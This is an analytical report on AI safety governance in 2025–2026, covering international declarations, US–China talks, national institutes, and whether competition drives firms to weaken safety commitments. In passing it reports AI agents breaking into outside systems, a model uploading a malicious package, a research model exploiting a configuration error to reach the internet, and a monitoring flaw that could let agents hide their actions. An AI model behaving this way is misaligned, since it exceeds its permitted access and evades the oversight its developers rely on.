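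The wider membership came with somewhat weaker content. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people had discussed national security and loss of control in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that none of this appeared in the official outcome. The declaration also left out the question of who controls the technology, although the United States and China together hold about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

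AI companies signed the separate New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Both measures are useful, but neither would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all.

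### What the signers of the Paris Call promised

Attitudes hardened in the summer of 2026, after AI agents broke into outside systems. The leaders whose joint statement called for mandatory testing that September also wanted UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and convene states when a model crossed a capability threshold. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) lists 20 countries behind the statement, including Canada, Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, though an earlier count had 21. On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to construct a "globalist scheme" to control AI.

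France did not sign that statement either, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron convened about 50 participants in Paris and by video to agree on a text of his own. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

The Paris Call is more concerned with dangerous models than the New Delhi Declaration was. The signers promised:

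- a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse in cyberattacks and weapons, and loss of control;
- publication of the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, with a shared public repository;
- strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation; and
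- better sharing of information about serious incidents, with early warnings.

Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control. This covers models in training and those used only internally, where problems would be hardest for outsiders to see. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

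Several of these promises are weaker than they look. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already allows some testing may not have to allow more. The promise to comply with national standards requires little in a country that has set none. The signers agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. They set no deadlines, and Stanciuc points out that they did not agree on shared limits on risk.

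Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the statement's contents, but he told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that such a statement would never work without regulators to follow it up. That may be too strong. If companies filled a public repository with comparable test results, each could see what its rivals were testing, which would be useful even without a regulator.

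### Who signed, and who only took part

The best-supported count of signatories to the international declaration on AI safety and security is six states and ten companies. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The list comes from the Canadian prime minister's office, as reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), which also names four civil society groups. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* gives the same totals.

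The official Dutch copy, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the states and leaves out Sakana AI. The most likely explanation is that someone copied the list of participants instead of the signatories. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that, according to the French presidency, the leaders of eight other countries joined the meeting. Those eight and France are the nine states on the Dutch page, but Al Bayan reports only six signatories. The matter is not quite settled, because Global News names Japan as an early supporter and a government's own document deserves some weight.

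The British and Japanese leaders' remarks at the meeting don't settle whether Japan stayed out. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and wanted to put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, called for closer technical exchanges but stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. If Japan did stay out, her remark about monitoring is the closest thing to a reason.

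The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the discussion, so the American government knew what was being proposed. Neither country appears to have publicly explained why it did not sign. Kratsios's objection to global governance does not apply well to the Call, since the signers left standards and oversight to national authorities. The Call remains open, but no later signatories were known as of early December 2026.

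### China, the United States and military AI

States have negotiated over military AI at a separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use.

The second summit met in Seoul in September 2024 and produced a "Blueprint for Action". Its supporters agreed that humans must keep control over all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, and that military AI must comply with national and international law. China attended but did not sign, and its embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to a request for comment. AFP's headline, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), overstates what China turned down, because the blueprint was not binding and set no penalties. The organisers had excluded Russia because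 of its invasion of Ukraine.

Two months after China declined the blueprint in Seoul, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the affirmation. This was the blueprint's central nuclear principle, so China's refusal was poor evidence that it wanted machines to control nuclear weapons. China may have disliked another part of the blueprint, or preferred to deal directly with the United States, its main rival.

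At the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, the United States joined China in declining to sign the pledge on human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. In all, 50 of the 85 countries present did not sign, though reports at the time concentrated on those two. The pledge was no more binding than the blueprint the Biden administration had endorsed, so the change of president is a more plausible explanation for the American refusal than stricter obligations.

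The table shows where three governments stood on the main texts.

| Date | Text | United States | China | United Kingdom | Reason for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Military AI call, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed | |
| September 2024 | Military AI blueprint, Seoul | Endorsed | Declined | Endorsed | China: none given at the time |
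| February 2025 | Paris statement | Declined | Signed | Declined | US: excessive regulation. UK: unclear on governance, weak on national security |
| February 2026 | Military AI pledge, Spain | Declined | Declined | Signed | None known |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed | |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | Not a signer | Not a signer | Sources conflict | None known |

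Each of the three has accepted at least one agreement. China accepted both of the broad economic declarations but has not joined any military text since 2023. The United States endorsed the Seoul blueprint under Biden but has signed only one of the four later texts in the table, the New Delhi Declaration.

### What Trump and Xi agreed between themselves

The Trump administration has been more willing to deal with China directly. American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade in September 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to open a channel to communicate about AI incidents. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) also reported a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next high-level exchange due by November.

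The name can mislead because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, while the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

In a New York speech within about two days of the Paris Call meeting, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between them. "We also expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models," he said, as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* gives a similar account, taken from The Hindu. The two governments were still setting up the incident channel at that point.

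Testing models before release and warning each other about incidents are also central to the Paris Call. The American government was willing to discuss these subjects with its main rival in the same week that it did not sign a declaration about them. It may prefer talks in which no third country has a say. Trump's remarks fit that reading. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" but also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that people had to watch the technology and be careful.

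Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent, who then told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

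The first of these two points would cover a defensive system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person can react, while the second might not. A written text could settle which one the leaders meant, but VOA found that neither government had included the agreement in any written statement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments put it in writing.

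Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. Unless the two sides define which decisions humans must make, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends, and would then be involved in every decision without really making it.

On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gave no details of what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. No separate session of the dialogue was publicly known by early December, so the leaders' meeting may have been the exchange the White House promised for November.

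The United States and China have continued to compete over AI during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said afterwards that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China.

An incident channel could still prevent one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, without requiring either to slow down. It does less to build the confidence that countries need to cooperate in an assurance game, because a warning about an accident doesn't show whether the other side tests its models. Exchanging testing methods would do more to build that confidence, particularly if each side also shared some results.

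### National institutes under new names

Britain and the United States each set up a national AI safety institute after the Bletchley summit to test advanced models. Both governments have since removed "safety" from the institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the government declined to sign the Paris statement. Ministers said it would focus on crime and national security threats, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

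The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He wanted the centre to evaluate AI systems for security risks and help American companies innovate.

The new names signalled different priorities, but the institutes' technical work continued. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described how staff from both institutes had attacked their systems and found weaknesses, which the companies then worked to fix. CAISI is also part of an American project to develop standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The White House announced the project in New Delhi, on the same occasion that Kratsios rejected global governance.

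The institutes also work together through an international network that the United States helped to found in 2024. Its members have also dropped "safety" from its name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The signers of the Paris Call want to use the network to make test results easier to compare across countries. American specialists could take part in this practical work through the network even though their government did not sign the call.

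Changes in budget, staff and access to unreleased models would be better evidence of what these institutes can do than their names are. A renamed institute can still find a dangerous flaw if it keeps its access, but it can't do much without it.

### Looser rules at home

Some governments have also loosened or delayed their domestic rules, citing competition as a reason. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which included a requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government. Three days later, a new order made it American policy to sustain the country's "global AI dominance".

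In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered onerous. He argued that American companies could not win the AI race if they had to follow 50 different sets of rules. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so these laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

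California, New York and Illinois have instead passed laws imposing the safety and transparency duties described earlier. The threat in Trump's order evidently did not deter New York's governor, who signed the RAISE Act about a week later. She had, however, negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's law.

The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Companies were due to comply from August 2026 but now have until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. The European Commission defended the delay partly as a way to make European companies more competitive. Another reason was that the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. The delay does not affect the separate duties for general-purpose models.

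## Does one refusal lead to the next?

No developer is publicly known to have cited Anthropic's change as its reason for weakening its safety framework after February 2026. None is known to have used a competitor clause either. This is only weak evidence against the fear that one retreat sets off others, because nine months is short and a company can follow a rival without saying so. Safer practices have spread more visibly, and in the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their own work.

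### Four routes and a rival explanation

A refusal by one company or state could lead to another in four ways.

- **Copying.** A developer that has to write or revise a framework may take a rival's text as its model, loose wording included, without feeling any pressure to hurry. Shared phrases would be a sign of this.
- **Fear of falling behind.** A developer sees a rival skip tests and gain speed, so it skips tests too. It would do this even if the rival had never changed a published policy.
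- **Precedent.** A company that already wants to drop a promise waits until another company has taken the criticism for dropping a similar one. It would then have good reason to mention the other company.
- **Competitor clauses.** One developer's conduct meets a condition in another's policy, which then permits weaker safeguards. The clauses at Anthropic and OpenAI said "may", so a person at the company still had to decide to use them.

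How far a refusal spreads depends on how many careful rivals each developer needs to stay careful itself. In an invented example, five developers are all careful, but A, B, C and D will stay careful only while at least one, two, three and four of the others do, respectively. If E stops being careful for reasons of its own, D has only three careful rivals left and stops too. That leaves C with two, then B with one, then A with none, so all five end up careless. If D had needed only three careful rivals, A, B, C and D would all have stayed careful. A single refusal could therefore have a very large effect or almost none.

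A common cause could produce the same sequence of events without one refusal leading to the next. For example, President Trump revoked the previous administration's AI order on 20 January 2025, Google dropped its pledge on weapons two weeks later, and OpenAI added its competitor clause in April. Both companies may have been reacting to the new government, or to the same market, rather than to each other.

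The order of events is therefore weak evidence by itself. If eleven companies each revised their frameworks once a year, in randomly chosen months, there would be a 62% chance that at least one did so in the month after Anthropic's change. The evidence would be stronger if a company named its rival, borrowed its wording, or changed course when the supposed common cause had not affected it.

### An experiment with 338 people

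In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond to a rival when the rules of the race stay fixed. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company racing the other for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

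Unsafe development also paid more in each round. The table shows a player's points for the round.

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds, and every round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected average was nine rounds. The instructions gave the average as ten because of an arithmetic error that the researchers found later. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

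At the end of the race, only players who won or tied risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Under the 60% ceiling, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

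The next table shows the expected points per player in a nine-round race if both players always make the same choice, and how often participants chose unsafe development.

| Risk ceiling | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

Participants chose unsafe development more than half the time, even when a pair that always did so would lose nearly everything. The size of the prize helps explain this. Under the 90% ceiling, a player who chooses safe development eight times and unsafe development once against an always-safe rival will win by half a step and can expect about 99 points, while the rival gets 8.6. Each player therefore has a strong reason to take a small risk and to respond when the other does.

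The researchers registered their two main predictions in advance, so that they could not choose them after seeing the data, and neither held. They expected participants to play safe more often under the 90% ceiling than under the 60% one, and they expected a participant's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe play.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% ceiling after participants' behaviour differed from their original model's predictions. Unsafe play was more common in that group, but the difference was barely statistically significant. One figure caption gives the opposite result, though the averages and regressions both show that the 10% group was the riskiest. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of participants under the 10% ceiling and 23% under the 60% ceiling. After adjusting for nationality and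 other characteristics, the researchers found no significant difference between the ceilings.

### How much a rival's unsafe move mattered

After both predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They included only decisions from the second round onwards, so that each could be compared with the previous round. This analysis was exploratory, so its findings need confirmation in a new experiment.

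People tended to play unsafe after their rival had done so, and this was the clearest pattern. In a simple version of the analysis, a participant who otherwise had a 50% chance of playing unsafe had about a 70% chance after the rival played unsafe. In a version that let the effect vary with the state of the race, that figure was about 65% for a participant who had just played safe.

The effect was weaker in the preregistered statistical model, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout the race. In that model, the comparable figure was 57%, and the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

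The models' estimates can be expected to differ because a simple analysis can mistake habit for reaction. A habitual risk-taker may provoke a rival into unsafe play and then carry on as before, which would look like a response to the rival. The registered model guards against some of this. But a pair may also be risky because its members keep provoking each other, in which case the model removes part of the effect it is meant to measure. The true influence of a rival's move could lie anywhere between the two estimates, and the researchers warn against reading any of the estimates as cause and effect.

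The evidence about race position is weaker still, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, those who were ahead were less likely to play unsafe, but this result was significant only when the analysis included each participant's first-round choice. Among participants who had just played unsafe, the same estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to do so again. Fear of falling behind may have driven some choices, but participants responded more clearly to their rival's last move than to the score.

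The researchers also built a simulation with four types of player. One is always safe, one is always unsafe, and two copy their rival's last move, with one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. The always-unsafe type does best under the 10% ceiling, the copier that starts unsafe does best under the 60% ceiling, and the copier that starts safe does best under the 90% ceiling. The simulation matches the participants best when its players hardly respond to payoffs. At the best-fitting setting, a player who sees another type earning ten points more switches to it 52.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The simulation therefore offers a possible explanation for what people did, but its fit is not strong evidence for that explanation.

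### From two players to companies and states

It is easier to tell whether one choice influenced another in the experiment than in real cases. Participants in the same group faced identical rules, and no election or market boom came between rounds, so most of the shared causes that could explain matching choices in the history of AI policy were absent.

It can't show that competition made people choose unsafe development, however, because every participant had a rival. Unsafe development also earned more points per round whatever the rival did, so some participants might have chosen it even without a race. A comparison group playing alone would have helped settle this.

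Companies differ from the participants in ways that could push the result in either direction. Participants were anonymous and risked a few pounds, and their setbacks hurt nobody else. A developer could be more careful because its accidents can harm strangers, damage its reputation, and lead staff to resign or regulators to intervene. But its investors and the far larger sums at stake could make it less careful. A developer also usually has several rivals and, unlike a participant, can't see whether each of them recently skipped its tests, so it may respond to a rumour or fail to respond to something a rival did in secret.

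States resemble the participants even less. A government acts through ministries, armed forces and legislatures that may have different goals, and it can negotiate with its rival, which the participants could not.

The participants also had no promises to make or break. The experiment therefore bears on whether unsafe conduct provokes more unsafe conduct, but it provides little evidence about whether one company's refusal to sign a pledge makes another refuse. Participants were more likely to switch to safe play after a rival had played safe, as we would expect if people copy a rival's last move.

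### What followed Anthropic's change

Duffy and Eadicicco reported that Anthropic, in explaining its February 2026 rewrite, cited both the risk of falling behind its rivals and Washington's anti-regulatory mood. Both pressures applied to every American developer, so a wave of similar changes that spring would have been hard to attribute to Anthropic.

No wave of refusals is known to have happened. The record is fullest for OpenAI, and most of the changes it announced after its models broke into Hugging Face in July moved toward safety commitments. In one possible exception, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, that same month. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report was right, there is no known connection between the decision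 and Anthropic's policy.

For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the lack of a known case is weaker evidence, because their policies have attracted less scrutiny. No company is known to have used a competitor clause. OpenAI promised to acknowledge publicly any adjustment it made under its clause, so the lack of an announcement is modest evidence that it has not made one. The lack of an announcement from Google is little evidence, because Google made no such promise.

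The silence counts most against the precedent route, because a company that wants cover for a broken promise gains by pointing to someone who broke one earlier, whereas a company that copies a rival's weaker policy may prefer to hide the fact. Google's earlier move in the same direction also did not protect Anthropic from criticism. This may be because many people believed Anthropic had made a firm promise to pause, while Google had never claimed to have made one. The damage to a company's reputation seems to depend more on what people thought it had promised than on whether it was the first to retreat.

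Copying is a more plausible explanation for the spread of competitor clauses. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI adopted theirs in that order within about six months. Anthropic's came before the November 2024 election, so a change of government can't explain it. The change might explain the other two, and Google also had the Seoul deadline to meet. But developers that face the same rivals could easily think of similar clauses independently, and none of the three is known to have credited another.

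Some refusals did not spread. After Meta rejected the EU's Code of Practice, most of its American rivals still signed it in full. They face some of the same burdens in Europe, so if one prominent refusal were enough to bring down a commitment, it would likely have happened here. But the Code is backed by law, which made refusing it less attractive than refusing a voluntary pledge.

China's refusal of the Seoul blueprint on military AI does not appear to have led the United States to decline the next pledge. The United States had endorsed the blueprint, and its position changed only after a change of government. Britain and the United States both declined the Paris statement, but for nearly opposite reasons, so neither is likely to have simply copied the other. Britain may still have found it easier to decline because the United States did too.

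### When safer practices spread

Safety frameworks offer the longest record of imitation. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and say that many modelled theirs on it. OpenAI had its framework before the Seoul summit, so the promises made there can't explain it, though they probably explain some of the later ones. Companies can behave well because of a shared promise rather than each other's example, just as they can behave badly because of a change of government.

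Anthropic had hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. In February 2026 it said that some parts of the plan had "played out as we hoped, but others have not", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Other companies copied the idea of a framework more readily than they accepted strict limits on their own work, as one would expect if writing a framework is much easier than pausing development.

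Companies can also arrive at similar policies independently. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave, around five values that include honesty and minimising harm. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that this resembles the written "constitution" Anthropic uses for its models. OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic, or it may have wanted models that understand what people intend because one of its own agents had just hacked another company.

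The clearest case of one company answering another came in September 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay on the 12th, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called on the industry to slow down. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged to match that commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but is not known to have matched the commitment.

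This is better evidence of spread than any of the cases of weakening, because Altman was openly responding to a named rival's promise within days. His response may still have required less change from OpenAI than it seems, because METR and Redwood Research, another safety evaluator, had already carried out a pilot review of the company's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. Evaluators who find such weaknesses and may publish them do constrain a company, though modestly.

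Altman also said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). Other forces were still pushing the industry to accelerate (Cheng, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

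### Whether the 2026 pauses refute the race account

In August, OpenAI made its first pause of the period, stopping some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. It linked the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and the early warnings about Astra. Anthropic had its own incidents that summer. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company's Mythos 5 model had uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

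In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused the training of its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, The Straits Times reported. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

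OpenAI also abandoned the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Tom Duff Gordon, one of its policy executives, told a committee of British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough with alignment. He said this showed that "we are not racing to the bottom", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He was defending his company, so he had an obvious interest in that interpretation. The decision might also owe something to ordinary quality control, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions either, but OpenAI still gave up a planned release.

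Anthropic's delay in November is the hardest to explain as a reaction to an accident. Amodei wrote that it was "not due to any safety or security incidents" or a credible concern that one had occurred (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its next model. It moved staff to safety projects from the teams that make its models more capable (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It therefore gave up skilled work on new models as well as time. Models already on sale remained available, which limited the immediate loss of revenue.

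These decisions refute the strongest form of the race account. Earlier in the year, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no AI company could slow development alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. Anthropic then slowed development alone, without that help, for at least six weeks. OpenAI's pauses also came without any known promise from competitors to stop at the same time.

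A weaker version of the account still holds. Competition puts a careful company at a disadvantage, so companies are less careful than they would otherwise be. OpenAI has said much the same about itself. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that on 30 November the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without losing ground. By pausing despite the disadvantage and then asking for rules that would also bind its competitors, OpenAI behaved much like a player in an assurance game.

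OpenAI's August and September pauses also fit the idea that an incident can briefly matter more to a company than the race with its rivals. A break-in makes speed less attractive because another one could bring lawsuits, regulation or the loss of customers. It also affects several companies at once, so each can expect its rivals to be more careful for a while. If this idea is right, pauses should start soon after incidents and end once the company has fixed the immediate problem, as both of OpenAI's did.

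Bad publicity explains Anthropic's November delay less well. No new incident prompted the delay, and the summer's incidents were months old by then. A company reacting only to bad publicity would have had more reason to slow down in August. Those incidents could still have shaped the higher standard that Anthropic set itself, but Amodei's stated reason, that the next generation of models needed better protection than the company had ready, is at least as good an explanation.

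OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, published on the same day as Amodei's account of the delay, would make caution depend less on the latest accident. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards, starting with reliable monitoring of a model's behaviour, before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI published its own progress on this measure even though the figures were commercially sensitive, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Rivals could use these figures to match OpenAI's restraint, or to see how much progress they need to make to overtake it.

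As of early December, no rival was known to have matched Anthropic's delay, but Amodei had announced it only a few days earlier, so it was too soon to tell whether any would. The delay would be harder to maintain if a competitor released a much stronger model while Anthropic was still waiting to train its own.

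## Is the race the real reason, or a justification?

Anthropic's six-week delay showed that a frontier developer can slow down alone, so competition does not make restraint impossible. It may still make restraint too great a disadvantage for most developers most of the time. Companies and governments often say this when they turn down a commitment, but some researchers think it is largely an excuse. Many refusals may also have little to do with rivals, because the company or government dislikes what the commitment says.

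### The case that competition leaves little choice

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers, and officials may stop asking for its advice. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) thinks this pressure is real. His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, with only money and physical limits holding them back.

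Staying ahead could help safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to do extra safety work at the critical moment. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the basic idea, since a larger lead allows more caution.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on several things going right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to impose its safety rules on China without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and they doubt that the Trump administration would.

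Fear of losing can also drive a government whose rival isn't racing. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 strategy paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, which warns that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind. An official who thinks this way would be sincere in refusing restraint, even if that fear were mistaken.

### The case that the race is a story with beneficiaries

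In 2018, before ChatGPT existed, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* treated an actual AI race and talk of one as separate dangers. Either could make conflict more likely or encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, because research groups were competing for scarce talent and China had announced ambitious national goals.

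Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in his 2025 paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race, calling the story of a US–China race for global dominance a fiction in significant respects (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost exclusively in the West. Many who promote it stand to gain investment, looser rules or influence.

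He also writes that there is a real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most mental tasks, and that it is mainly between American companies. His argument therefore weakens a company's excuse if it blames China, but not if it blames its American competitors.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, gives examples of who has benefited from the race argument. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Scale AI, whose chief executive warned Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI, won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The researcher Samm Sacks described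 an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

The AI Now Institute calls the arms-race framing a "critical asset" for American AI companies. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the academic and policy literature, finds that the framing comes largely from officials and commentators who see AI as vital to national security, and that critics think it exaggerates China's abilities and promotes commercial interests.

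None of this proves the story false, since a company can profit from a true warning. But people have used it to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration cited the fear of losing to China to justify tight controls on chip exports, and the Trump administration has cited it to justify selling American technology as widely as possible. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for stricter controls. People who sincerely believe in a race can disagree about how to win it, but the race does little to explain why anyone chose one policy over the other.

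Talk of a race could also help create one. Transformer reports that at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, Sacks heard a Chinese participant complain that the new American AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. In an assurance game, a Chinese official who reads that claim becomes less confident that the Americans will be careful, and so has less reason to be careful. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the same worry from a collection of essays published at Cambridge University. But one anecdote and a plausible mechanism are weak evidence that this has already happened.

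The critique also rests on fewer independent sources than it might seem to. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote the 2018 and 2025 papers and the study behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on him for much of their case against the race story.

### Refusals that would make sense without a rival

Some governments and companies might have refused the same texts even if they had been the only AI developers in the world. Britain said the Paris statement was unclear on governance and weak on security, and did not blame competitors. Meta complained about legal uncertainty in the EU's Code. Michael Kratsios objected to international bodies having any central control over AI.

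People also disagree about the danger. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. Someone who believes this has little reason to accept costly safety duties designed for AGI, whatever China does.

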